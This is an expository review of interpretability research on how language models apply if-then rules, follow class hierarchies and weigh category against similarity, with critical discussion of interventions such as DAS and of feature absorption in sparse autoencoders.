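The researchers predicted that a large model trained on prompts with one distracting chain would also answer correctly when there were more. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, and it then gave the correct answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to choose between two endings.

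But this check covered only Llama's outputs, and another mechanism could produce the same result. The model could use the "human" stored at "mortal" to find the earlier "human", then copy "Socrates" from there to "mortal". A single search from the final "Socrates" would then find "mortal". In theory this mechanism needs fewer layers for long chains, although the small model didn't learn it.

Reversing the premises could help distinguish the two explanations. If "human mortal" came before "Socrates human", a search that starts from the final "Socrates" would still work, but the alternative would fail because "mortal" couldn't attend to the later "human". The researchers' prompts always put the first step of a chain before the second.

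### Heads that apply if-then rules

*A Implies B* (2024) traces rule-following inside pretrained models. A typical problem, with the letters changed, is:

- Rules: P or Q implies R. S implies T.
- Facts: P is true. Q is false. S is true.
- Question: What is the truth value of R?

The model has to begin its answer with the fact that settles the question, "P" here, so it must choose both the right rule and the right fact before it writes anything. Mistral-7B solved about 70% of these problems and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B, which is larger than most models in this research, solved 86% on a version that also included "and" rules.

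To find the important heads, the researchers patched in activations from prompts that asked about T instead of R. They identified 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B, with four roles:

| Role | Example | Where the example head attends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locate the rule | 19.11 | From the letter in the question to the conclusion of its rule (over 85% of attention) |
| Move the rule's information | 23.6 | From the end of the prompt to the letter in the question (about 50%) |
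| Process the facts | 26.12 | From the end of the prompt to the relevant fact (about 60%) |
| Decide | 30.9 | From the end of the prompt to the letter that starts the answer (about 80%) |

The researchers tested each role by intervention:

- **Locating.** They swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. They then patched only the heads' keys, the vectors that determine which positions attract attention. This made the locating heads look in the wrong place, and it hurt the answer more than patching other heads' keys did.
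- **Moving.** Patching the moving heads' values had a large effect, but patching their queries and keys did not. These heads seem to look in a fixed place and carry forward whatever is there.
- **Processing facts.** They switched which of P and Q was true, so the answer changed from P to Q. In Mistral, patching the keys of one group of fact heads closed 34% of the gap between the two answers. No other group came close.
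- **Deciding.** Patching the Mistral decision heads' keys in the same experiment had little effect, but patching the queries of one of them closed about 28% of the gap. The decision heads therefore seem to get the truth values from other heads instead of reading them directly.

The researchers also held every head outside the circuit at its value from the prompt with the other question. Gemma-2-9B's 13-head circuit then preserved 94% of the normal logit difference, and Mistral's circuit preserved 98%. On this scale, −100% means the model prefers the other question's answer as strongly as it normally prefers the correct one. When the researchers removed one group of heads at a time from Gemma's circuit, the score fell to −97% without the locating heads, −40% without the moving heads, 17% without the fact heads and −111% without the decision heads.

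This test also left the MLPs active and the model's earlier processing of the rules and facts intact, so it shows only that these heads can carry the information that depends on the question.

Mistral and Gemma-2-9B reuse their locating and decision heads when they write out the rule after the first fact. Gemma-2-27B has similar families of heads, plus some that attend to "and" or "or". More of its fact heads affect the output directly instead of working through the decision heads.

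The researchers also trained three-layer transformers on these problems alone. Unlike the pretrained models, these small models mixed processing the facts with writing the answer, and their second layer already held a partial answer. This difference is a reason to be cautious about Guo and colleagues' suggestion that large models learn the same procedure as their small one.

### Longer chains in made-up ontologies

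The if-then problems contain no classes or individuals. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset that has both. Each problem uses a small generated ontology, a set of classes arranged from narrower to wider, with properties attached. A simple problem might state that Max is a wumpus, wumpuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright, then ask whether Max is bright. The class names are invented, and distracting sentences make guessing harder.

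In a 2022 study, the best GPT-3 model tested usually applied the rules correctly. On five-step problems with invented classes, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid. It often failed because it chose a valid step that led away from the answer. For example, it might conclude that a carnivore is a mammal when the question was whether it eats plants. When the premises came in the reverse of the order needed, accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance. The model did much better when the classes and facts were real. Current models are far more capable, but distinguishing between applying a rule and choosing one is still useful for studying what happens inside them.

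In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B as it wrote out solutions to PrOntoQA problems. They divided each solution into ten subtasks of three types: deciding what to do next, copying a statement and inferring a new one. The inference subtasks included concluding that Max, the named individual, belongs to a wider class and, separately, that Max has that class's property.

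They found that most of the important heads mattered for all three types, although they had expected a separate circuit for each. The heads they selected for inference also did well on all ten subtasks. Some of the heads that most strongly wrote the answer were the same for the class conclusion and the property conclusion. This is some evidence that the model uses some of the same parts for member-of inference and property inheritance.

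It isn't strong evidence, though. The researchers measured the output of these heads, not how much the answer depended on each one. The wider circuit also needed about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads to keep over 90% of the original accuracy. Two random sets of 400 heads would share about 156, so some overlap between subtasks would occur by chance.

The model also had several routes to the same answer. Some heads took it from the question, others from steps the model had already written, and a few from the worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same word had a different role. All the heads that wrote answers were in layer 16 or later, about halfway through the model. In earlier layers, only a non-linear probe could detect whether two invented classes were related, and the researchers didn't test whether the model used that information.

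Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, found related evidence in the original LLaMA-7B. They used the model's attention patterns to partly recover which rules and facts a problem required and in what order. Removing the attention heads they identified reduced accuracy. However, their problems from ProofWriter, another set of rule-based puzzles, required at most one step of inference beyond finding the relevant statements.

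A clearer account of longer chains comes from a small model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through 16-node trees. The prompt listed the tree's links in random order, then named the goal and the root. The model output the correct path from the root to the goal for 99.7% of unseen trees.

The first layer attached each parent to its child, much as in Guo and colleagues' model. Each later layer moved up one level from the goal towards the root. In a tree of classes with "sparrow" as the goal and "animal" as the root, one layer would go from sparrow to bird and the next from bird to animal. To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. Performance was almost unchanged for paths of up to five links.

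When a path was too long to trace up the tree in five layers, the model worked on several sections of the tree in parallel at different token positions and combined them at the end. It also had a fallback that checked whether the next nodes were dead ends.

A model can fail on a long chain even when it has the right mechanism. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that heads favouring the correct answer can still be active, but other heads favouring errors override them. Removing the heads that favour errors can restore the correct answer.

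### Are class rules and if-then rules handled alike?

"All humans are mortal" means that for any x, if x is human, then x is mortal. Applying it to Socrates means substituting Socrates for x and using the if-then rule. Plain if-then rules and class rules both require the model to match a term in a fact with a term in a rule, so the same matching heads could serve both. But with a class rule, the model must also keep track of the individual, so that if the prompt mentions Socrates and Rex, it attaches "mortal" to the right one.

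The mechanisms described so far work in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues' model starts with the individual and moves forward to the conclusion, while the circuit in *A Implies B* starts with the conclusion and moves back through the rule to a fact. This difference may come from the prompts rather than the type of rule. The prompt "Socrates is" supplies the individual and leaves the conclusion open, while a question about R's truth value supplies the conclusion.

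*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) uses interchange interventions to study if-then rules and universal statements in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models. In GPT-2, swapping information about if-then rules in early layers often changed the output as predicted, but swapping it in later layers rarely did. For universal statements, the success rate never fell below about 40% in any of the models. This suggests that the models process the two types of rule at different depths. But comparing results layer by layer doesn't show whether the parts of a model found with one type of rule also work for the other.

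*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* comes closer to a transfer test. It uses rules about letters to find heads involved in three decisions: which premise to use, whether to add another and which rule to apply. For each decision, patching about 3% of the model's heads restored most of the correct behaviour. Ablating these heads also greatly reduced performance on PrOntoQA, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote their solutions in the right format after the heads were ablated, so the drop wasn't just a failure to follow a template.

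This suggests that letter rules and class rules share some important heads. But the researchers expected heads to keep their roles only across datasets with the same task and format, so the result may not extend to ordinary sentences. The heads also mattered somewhat for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. None of these studies identified the heads for class rules and the heads for if-then rules separately, then tested each set on both kinds of rule.

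### Matching pairs instead of inferring an order

Training a transformer on single steps doesn't always teach it to combine them. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, studied transitive inference, such as concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. They trained two-layer transformers on rankings of seven images. Each prompt used a new ranking and gave the order of each adjacent pair. The training questions were also about adjacent pairs.

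The models learned to answer those questions almost perfectly but didn't infer the order of more distant items. They beat chance when a question included the first or last item, but this required no inference because the first item always wins in the pairs shown and the last always loses.

The researchers found attention heads that matched the pair in the question to the same pair earlier in the prompt and copied its label. When they removed most of the second-layer heads, accuracy depended on how strongly the remaining ones did this. Adding MLPs didn't produce transitive inference either.

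The models weren't necessarily wrong. Nothing in their training showed that the relation was transitive, so matching pairs was a perfectly good solution. As the researchers point out, the experiment reveals what a model tends to learn, not what it is able to learn. Several changes to the training did lead to transitive inference:

- **Training on distant pairs.** When the training questions included non-adjacent items, the models learned to infer their order.
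- **Keeping one ranking throughout training.** The models then stored the ranking in their weights and could order distant items, even though they had trained only on adjacent pairs.
- **Training on linear regression first.** The researchers trained a model to predict numbers from examples of a linear relationship, then tested it on rankings without further training. It made transitive inferences, and the matching heads were absent.

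The researchers think regression helps because it makes a model more likely to give each item a number. If A's number is greater than B's, and B's is greater than C's, then A's must be greater than C's.

They also tested seven pretrained language models with two prompts, one telling the model to imagine the items on a number line and the other on a circle, where the order can wrap around. The number line worked better for every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B. The advantage was greatest when the stated order contradicted or scrambled real-world knowledge, so the models had to rely on the prompt. The researchers didn't examine the models' internals, so the result doesn't show that the number-line prompt activated a numerical ranking.

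A ranking isn't enough to represent class inclusion, because it can order two classes even when neither is a subclass of the other. Suppose a model assigned 1 to sparrows, 2 to birds, 3 to fish and 4 to animals, and treated each class as a subclass of every class with a higher number. It would correctly conclude that sparrows are animals, but also that sparrows are fish.

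## Do models pass properties from a class to its members by category or by similarity?

A model could also use similarity instead of class inclusion. It could infer that robins have whatever property birds have because its vectors for "robin" and "bird" are alike, without representing that a robin is a kind of bird. Psychologists have long debated whether people reason by category or by similarity.

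### The debate in psychology

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store categories as a hierarchy joined by is-a links, and store each property only at the highest level where it applies. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic give the example that if "breathes" is stored only with animals, a person has to go from Airedale to dog to mammal to animal to work out that Airedale terriers breathe. Each extra link should take extra time. Some experiments found this delay, but others did not.

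The rival view is that people classify things by comparing features. They conclude that Airedales are animals because Airedales breathe, reproduce and move by themselves, as animals do. Comparing features requires no stored hierarchy, and it explains why people take longer to classify unusual members of a category.

In 1998 Steven Sloman reported that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. Someone who only followed an is-a link would treat the two alike. Sloman concluded that people might be computing similarity instead. Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, found that the effect persists even when statements contain the word "all". The 21 students in their study accepted 72% of statements such as "All sofas have backrests", but only 51% of statements such as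 "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests".

But similarity can't explain every inference. If a friend bought a kind of dog called a muffelet, you would expect it to have four legs and probably to bark, even though you know no features of muffelets to compare with those of dogs. Murphy and colleagues taught people invented hierarchies in four experiments and found Collins and Quillian's delay only in the last, in which people memorised pairs of category names. They concluded that people can reason through a hierarchy but find it difficult and avoid it when they can.

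### How similarity could pass for an is-a circuit

A model could compare its vectors for two nouns and pass on a property whenever their similarity is above some threshold. It would pass the property from birds to robins but not from birds to spoons. Researchers who tested it only on such pairs could mistake this comparison for a reusable is-a circuit, because they could locate the parts that make it, show that ablating them ruins the answers, and find that the same parts work for tools and vehicles.

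Category and similarity lead to different inferences in harder cases. One measure based on human judgements puts similarity to "bird" at 0.82 for penguins and 0.92 for bees. Any similarity threshold low enough to let penguins inherit the properties of birds would also let bees inherit them.

Researchers had already looked for typicality effects in language models. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) used 12,180 pairs of premises and conclusions to test whether models extend a property from robins to all birds more readily than from penguins. But those inferences go from a member to its class, and the study measured only the models' outputs.

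### Crossing category with similarity

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied how models pass properties from a class to its members, and also examined the models' internals. A typical question was whether robins are daxable, given that birds are. Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not answer from memory.

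The researchers took 2,016 true pairs, such as toy and doll, from a database of everyday objects. The pairs covered 44 classes. For each class, they added as many non-members as members, half of them the objects most similar to the class and half the least similar. This gave 4,032 pairs. They made two versions of the data, each with its own measure of similarity:

- **The word-sense measure** compares vectors that a language model produced from text. It has separate vectors for a word's different senses, such as the bat that flies and the bat used in sport.
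- **The human-derived measure** comes from experiments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. People had judged only specific objects, so the researchers represented each class by the average of its members' vectors.

These are some of Gemma-2-9B's answers about garden tools, with the human-derived similarities:

| Object | Garden tool? | Similarity to "garden tool" | Probability of "yes" |
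| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Here the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are scaled to add up to 1. Both category and similarity seem to matter. The model was more willing to give the property to a hose than to a spear, even though the hose is less similar to the class. But it also gave "yes" a much higher probability for the spear than for the ham, and narrowly answered "yes" for the spear.

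The researchers tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all tuned to follow instructions, because the untuned versions did worse. Taxonomic sensitivity, the share of pairs for which a model preferred the correct answer, was 0.84–0.90 on the word-sense version and 0.79–0.85 on the human-derived one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores hardly changed when half the questions used another invented property, "have feps". When the premise and the question mentioned different properties, the models correctly preferred "no" 83–98% of the time, so they were not responding to the nouns alone.

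The models were also more likely to answer yes when similarity was higher, with correlations of 0.26–0.42 for the word-sense measure and 0.59–0.68 for the human-derived one. These figures exaggerate the separate effect of similarity, because members tend to be more similar to their class than non-members are. When the four kinds of pair are averaged separately, the models mostly answered yes for members, even dissimilar ones, and no for non-members, even similar ones. The exception was Llama-3-8B, which tended to answer yes for similar non-members on the human-derived version.

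A model told that "birds are daxable" isn't necessarily wrong to be less confident about penguins than robins. The sentence doesn't mean that all birds are daxable, just as "birds fly" doesn't mean that penguins do. Jönsson and Hampton make the same point about experiments on people. But this doesn't justify applying a property of garden tools to a spear, which isn't a garden tool.

### Locating "B is a kind of A"

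Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the hypothesis that, given a premise class A, a second class B and a property, the models compute whether A has the property and whether B is a kind of A. Under this hypothesis, a model outputs "yes" only if both are true.

To find where a model represents "B is a kind of A", the researchers used DAS, the method described earlier that learns which directions in a vector to swap. Suppose the base prompt is about birds and orchids, and the source prompt is about birds and robins. Swapping in the source's value for "B is a kind of A" should change the answer about orchids from no to yes. They trained DAS on 3,000 pairs of prompts and tested it on 1,018 others, at several layers and token positions.

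Swaps at the premise noun had little effect, which makes sense because at "birds" the model hasn't yet reached "robins" and can't have compared them. Swaps at the last token of the second noun worked much better, reaching accuracies of 0.73 in Mistral-7B and 0.74 in Gemma-2-9B on the human-derived version. The best layer in Mistral was 10, and the effect in Gemma was concentrated in layers 10 to 20. At the prompt's final token, swaps in later layers reached 0.83 in Mistral and 0.85 in Gemma. The models seem to relate the two nouns at the second one, then move the result to the final token.

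The swaps at the final token are hard to interpret because a subspace that held only the yes-or-no answer would also pass the test. In these prompts A always has the property, so the answer is yes exactly when B is a kind of A. The result at the second noun is less open to this objection, because the prompt doesn't name the property until later.

Asking about a different property from the one in the premise would help to distinguish the relation "B is a kind of A" from a "yes" verdict. Suppose a model is told that birds are daxable and asked whether orchids have feps. Inserting the relation should leave the answer at no, whereas inserting the verdict should change it to yes.

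### A control with arbitrary words

DAS might also produce an effect that comes more from its own training than from the model's normal computation. To check this, the researchers ran it again with "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The models have no reason to link either word with category membership. If DAS did equally well on this task, its success with "yes" and "no" would be weak evidence of how the models inherit properties.

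The control always scored lower than the real task, but sometimes only slightly. On the human-derived version, its best score was 0.77 in Mistral and 0.79 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for the real task. Gemma's 0.79 came at the final token. At the second noun, the control in Gemma scored no higher than about 0.61, compared with 0.74 for the real task. This is another reason to trust the result at the second noun more than the one at the final token.

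The scoring method also inflated the control's score. It counted a swap as successful if the right word became more probable than its rival, even if both were very unlikely. No swap made "chart" or "view" the model's most likely next word, so the control would have scored zero under a rule that required this. Most of the real results would have barely changed.

### When category and similarity disagree

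A subspace that passes these tests could still represent similarity instead of category. The researchers first trained DAS only on pairs where the two agree (similar members and dissimilar non-members), then tested it on pairs where they conflict (dissimilar members and similar non-members). Accuracy dropped in every model. In Mistral, on the human-derived version, the best score fell from 0.91 on agreeing pairs to 0.68 on conflicting ones. The training pairs didn't distinguish category from similarity, so the drop mainly shows that DAS could find similarity information in the models.

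The decisive test used the subspaces trained on all four kinds of pair, where following similarity would often give the wrong answer. These are the best scores for each model:

| Model | Similarity measure | Model's own accuracy | Swaps, all kinds of pair | Swaps, conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Word-sense | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Word-sense | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
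| Llama-3-8B | Word-sense | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Word-sense | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Human-derived | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Human-derived | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human-derived | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Human-derived | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Accuracy fell by 0.17 or 0.18 on the human-derived version, but by only 0.03 to 0.05 on the word-sense version. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity appear to be "fundamentally entangled" in the models. That conclusion seems too strong given the word-sense results, and there are several reasons to be cautious about the larger drop.

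In the conflicting pairs, similarity always points to the wrong answer, so a subspace that carried only similarity should score close to zero. The actual score of 0.63 means the result still followed category in most cases.

Category and similarity also agreed more often on the human-derived measure (671 of the 1,018 test pairs, or 66%) than on the word-sense measure (536, or 53%), and the training pairs had about the same proportions. In training, DAS could therefore gain something from using similarity on the human-derived version wherever the model's information about category was weak, but almost nothing on the word-sense version.

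This imbalance arises partly because the human-derived measure represents a class as the average of its members' vectors, which makes an object's similarity to the class close to a measure of how typical it is. The conflicting pairs are therefore largely borderline cases. Some of the labels may also be debatable, since the classes include vague ones such as "breakfast", "accessory" and "home decor".

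The drop might come from models misjudging borderline cases, not from the subspace mixing two kinds of information. In every row of the table, the swaps' accuracy on all kinds of pair is within 0.04 of the model's own accuracy, as we would expect if a swap copies the model's judgement of the source pair, right or wrong. For example, if Gemma judges that a spear is a garden tool, a swap that copies this judgement perfectly counts as a failure. Testing only pairs that the model gets right would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper describes such a filter only for a separate test of direction.

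However, the word-sense results don't rule out that the models rely on similarity. The models' answers correlated less with the word-sense measure, so it may not reflect whatever similarity they compute very well. Setting category against the wrong kind of similarity would produce only a small drop, even if the models thoroughly mixed category with the kind they do use.

One result is hard to fit into either account. When the researchers trained DAS on Gemma-2-9B using only agreeing pairs from the human-derived version, it scored up to 0.86 on conflicting pairs. When they trained it on all kinds of pair, including conflicting ones, it scored only 0.67. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The result suggests that Gemma does have a subspace that mostly follows category, but that DAS doesn't always find it.

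Overall, the evidence supports the view that models judge by category, but less reliably for borderline cases. It doesn't show that models can't represent category separately from similarity. A good further test would use an invented kind, such as muffelets. If a prompt states that muffelets are dogs and that dogs are daxable, the model has no stored features of muffelets to compare with those of dogs. If the subspace found with familiar objects also controlled the answer about muffelets, similarity between stored concepts could not explain the result.

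### Does the subspace know which class is wider?

Similarity is the same in both directions, but subclass-of is not. For example, robins are a kind of bird, but not the reverse. The researchers therefore reversed the questions in an appendix, asking whether birds are daxable given that robins are.

The models often failed to distinguish the two directions. Their answers changed from yes to no in 24% of cases for Gemma-2-2B, 37% for Mistral, 38% for Llama and 49% for Gemma-2-9B. Answering yes both times can be reasonable, since a property of robins is some evidence about birds in general, so the answers alone can't show whether a model represents the direction of the relation.

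The researchers took cases in which a swap had changed the answer from no to yes, reversed the nouns in both prompts and repeated the swap. If the swapped subspace carried only similarity, the swap should have worked about equally well both ways. At the second noun, it still produced a yes in only 7–8% of cases in Gemma-2-9B and 6–16% in Llama, but in 29–40% in Mistral and 71–77% in Gemma-2-2B. A different wording cut Gemma-2-2B's figure to 22–27%, so much of its high rate came from the prompt.

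For the two larger models, this is better evidence of a real subclass-of representation than the conflicting pairs. It isn't conclusive, because DAS was trained only on questions whose second noun was the narrower one. The reversed swaps might have failed because "birds" was an unfamiliar kind of word in that position.

One subspace in each model worked for classes as different as food, weapons and musical instruments, which is some evidence of reuse across concepts. But the researchers don't describe holding out whole classes from training, so the subspace could have learned something about each class. All the pairs were concrete objects related by subclass-of, so the results don't cover abstract concepts or individuals such as Socrates.

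### How the pattern develops during training

Models learn real categories from text that both lists the properties of things and states what kind of thing they are. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether the properties alone are enough. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree:

- All eight share two properties.
- Each group of four shares two more.
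- Each pair within a group shares another two.

Two entities in the same pair therefore share six properties, two from different pairs in the same group share four, and two from different groups share two. The training text consisted of sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in which the entity and its property are both made-up words. It never named a category or said that one thing was a kind of another.

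The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, for 5,000 training steps. The invented facts made up about 2–4% of the text. One entity in the pair also had an extra property, the probe, which the text never mentioned for its partner. Each of the six entities outside the pair had its own extra property, which served as a control. If a model generalises by category, it should attribute the probe property to the partner more readily than it attributes the controls.

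The researchers measured this as the induction advantage:

log p(probe | partner) − average of log p(control | partner)

If the model gives the probe a probability of 0.02 and each control 0.01, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that did not use the categories would score about zero. The result is an average over 12 sentence templates, ten of which were not in the training text.

In Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B, all the probabilities rose during training but gradually separated. The models gave the highest probability to facts they had seen, followed by the probe property for the partner and then the controls. Both the memorised facts and the generalisation faded within a few hundred steps after training on the invented sentences stopped.

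The main causal evidence comes from changing the data. When the researchers removed the shared properties, the models no longer favoured the probe over the controls, so the shared properties must have produced the effect. In another experiment, models trained on one grouping and then on a conflicting one gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that started fresh.

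Training also made the models' internal vectors more similar for entities with more properties in common. A clustering method then recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's vectors and nearly all of it from Pythia-160M's, which it had failed to do before training. But the researchers did not intervene on these vectors, so they haven't shown that the models use this arrangement to generalise. A direct test would be to swap the part of the vector that partners share with the corresponding part from another pair, and check whether the property the model predicts changes too.

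The experiment also can't separate the effects of category and similarity, because the entities in a pair are by design the ones with the most in common. It shows that something much like category-based reasoning can develop from shared properties alone, without is-a statements. This makes the similarity explanation more plausible for real models but doesn't establish it, since real text contains many sentences like "a sparrow is a bird". The experiment also tests inference from one member to another, as from robins to sparrows, rather than from a class to its members.

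Sobotka and colleagues regard a label such as "is an animal" as just another shared property. If models treat it that way, reading that sparrows are animals would make "sparrow" more similar to the names of other animals, without creating a separate link for passing on properties. Their training text didn't include such labels, so this remains untested.

Models generalised more strongly if they had done more ordinary training first, but larger models generalised less. The advantage was greatest in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and was smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. Larger Pythia models also memorised the facts faster, so the researchers suggest they had less need to group the entities. But every model was trained on the same amount of invented text, at the learning rate from its original training, and either condition could have affected the comparison. The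 result doesn't show that larger models are worse at using categories in general.

Learned groupings also affected how models used new information in a prompt. The researchers trained Pythia-1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties only, then introduced the probe and control properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions of the new facts, the models extended the probe property to the partner more than they extended the controls. When the prompt instead listed properties that implied a different grouping, the models came to follow that grouping as the examples accumulated. The prompt can therefore override groupings learned in training, so a circuit for inheritance would have to take its categories from both training and the prompt.

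## Are "instance of" and "subclass of" held apart from the other facts about a thing?

A model that can say Amsterdam is a city can often also say which country it is in and what language its people speak. If the model holds the class separately, researchers should be able to change it without changing the other facts. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tested this for both instance-of and subclass-of in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* They ran their benchmark, Mechanistic Interpretability for Ontology Engineering (MIOE), on two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their best swaps changed the class about half the time, but also changed many of the other facts.

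### Two demands on one swap

Suppose the base subject is Amsterdam and the source subject is Australia. The researchers copy part of the vector at "Australia" into the vector at "Amsterdam". They make the same swap in two prompts, and a successful swap has to pass both:

- "Amsterdam is an instance of" should now continue with "country" instead of "city".
- "Amsterdam belongs to the country of" should still continue with "Netherlands".

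The scores come from an earlier benchmark for facts about cities, Nobel laureates, objects and other subjects, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAVEL*:

- **Cause** is the share of class questions on which the answer changes to the source's class.
- **Iso**, for isolation, is the share of questions about other facts on which the base's own answer survives.
- **Disentangle** is the average, (Cause + Iso) / 2.

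A swap that did nothing would average about 0.5 across Cause and Iso. It would never produce the new class, so Cause would be 0, but Iso would be 1 because Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that the unaltered model answered correctly. They don't report this baseline or the score for copying the whole vector, which was only 0.405 when Huang and colleagues tried it on new subjects in Llama-2-7B. An average just above 0.5 can reflect a real effect only if Cause is well above zero.

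The data come mainly from Wikidata, with 1,099 subjects in 54 classes for instance-of and 1,113 subjects in 39 classes for subclass-of. One test uses new subjects with familiar wordings, and another uses familiar subjects with new wordings. Neither test leaves whole classes out of training, so the results show reuse across members of known classes but don't show whether it extends to new classes.

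### Five ways to choose what to swap

Zhang and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE).** This small network rewrites a vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers train it without labels, pick the features that best predict the class, and swap those.
- **Coordinate mask (DBM).** This method learns which of the vector's own numbers to copy.
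- **DAS.** This method, described earlier, learns a subspace to swap.
- **MDBM and MDAS.** These are versions of the previous two with a second training goal, preserving the answers about other facts.

These are the best single-layer results for Qwen3-8B on new subjects:

| Method | Instance-of: Cause | Iso | Disentangle | Subclass-of: Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
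| SAE | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| DBM | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.334 | 0.431 |
| MDBM | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.440 |
| DAS | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| MDAS | 0.527 | 0.658 | **0.592** | 0.496 | 0.530 | **0.513** |

The methods ranked in the same order in Qwen3-4B. The researchers report each method's score at the layer and setting that did best on these same subjects, which slightly inflates the scores. With new wordings, the MDAS subspaces in the table scored 0.587 and 0.542.

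DAS can isolate information that a mask can't. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, with class information along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and country information along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). A mask copies whole coordinates, and copying either one changes both kinds of information. DAS can copy along (0.6, 0.8) alone, which changes only the class information. The masks for instance-of in Qwen3-8B copied more than half of the 4,096 coordinates, so it isn't surprising that they disturbed other facts.

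Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the class, so its training does not discourage such disturbance. Adding the second goal raised Iso for instance-of from 0.579 to 0.658 and lowered Cause from 0.589 to 0.527. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with subspace size. Larger subspaces generally changed more target answers but preserved fewer others.

The SAE had two disadvantages. It wasn't trained on swaps, and a feature that predicts the class may have little effect on the answer. It also reconstructs vectors imperfectly, so passing a vector through it can damage facts the swap wasn't meant to change. Zhang and colleagues trained small SAEs on vectors from the benchmark's class prompts. Larger ones trained on general text might do better.

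Other tests also favour DAS. On new subjects in Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues measured Disentangle scores of 0.601 for MDAS, 0.565 for DAS and 0.486 for an SAE. *MIB* (2025) found that in Gemma-2 2B, DAS isolated a city's country much better than swapping the whole vector.

But the best single-layer MDAS subspaces in Qwen3-8B had 2,048 dimensions, half of the space, so they are far from being small components dedicated to one relation.

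### Feature absorption

Another weakness of SAEs is a particular danger for is-a research. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a general feature can fail to activate on some of its cases because a narrower feature activates instead, which they call feature absorption. For example, a "bird" feature might activate on robins and penguins but not on sparrows, because a "sparrow" feature already includes the information that a sparrow is a bird.

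Absorption follows from the way researchers train SAEs. An SAE turns a vector z into feature activations f and then into a reconstruction ẑ:

f = σ(Wₑz + bₑ), ẑ = W_d f + b_d,

where σ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, often the sum of the activations. Suppose the vector for "sparrow" is b + s, where b and s are perpendicular directions of length one that stand for "bird" and "sparrow". The SAE can represent it in two ways:

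1. Separate features for b and s are both active at 1, for a total of 2.
2. One feature points along b + s, scaled to length one, and is active at √2, or about 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the smaller penalty. Training therefore favours a sparrow feature that includes "bird", and a bird feature that stays off for sparrows.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy, and demonstrated it in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's feature for the first did not activate if the second was present.

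They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared when they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature dominates.

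In a class hierarchy, the narrow class always implies the wide one, which is the condition that produces absorption. A researcher who saw that the bird feature was inactive on sparrows might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent sparrows as birds. Swapping the bird feature would change the class the model assigns to robins but not to sparrows, as if the model used different mechanisms for the two species. Swapping the sparrow feature would change the class assigned to sparrows, but also anything else that feature encodes.

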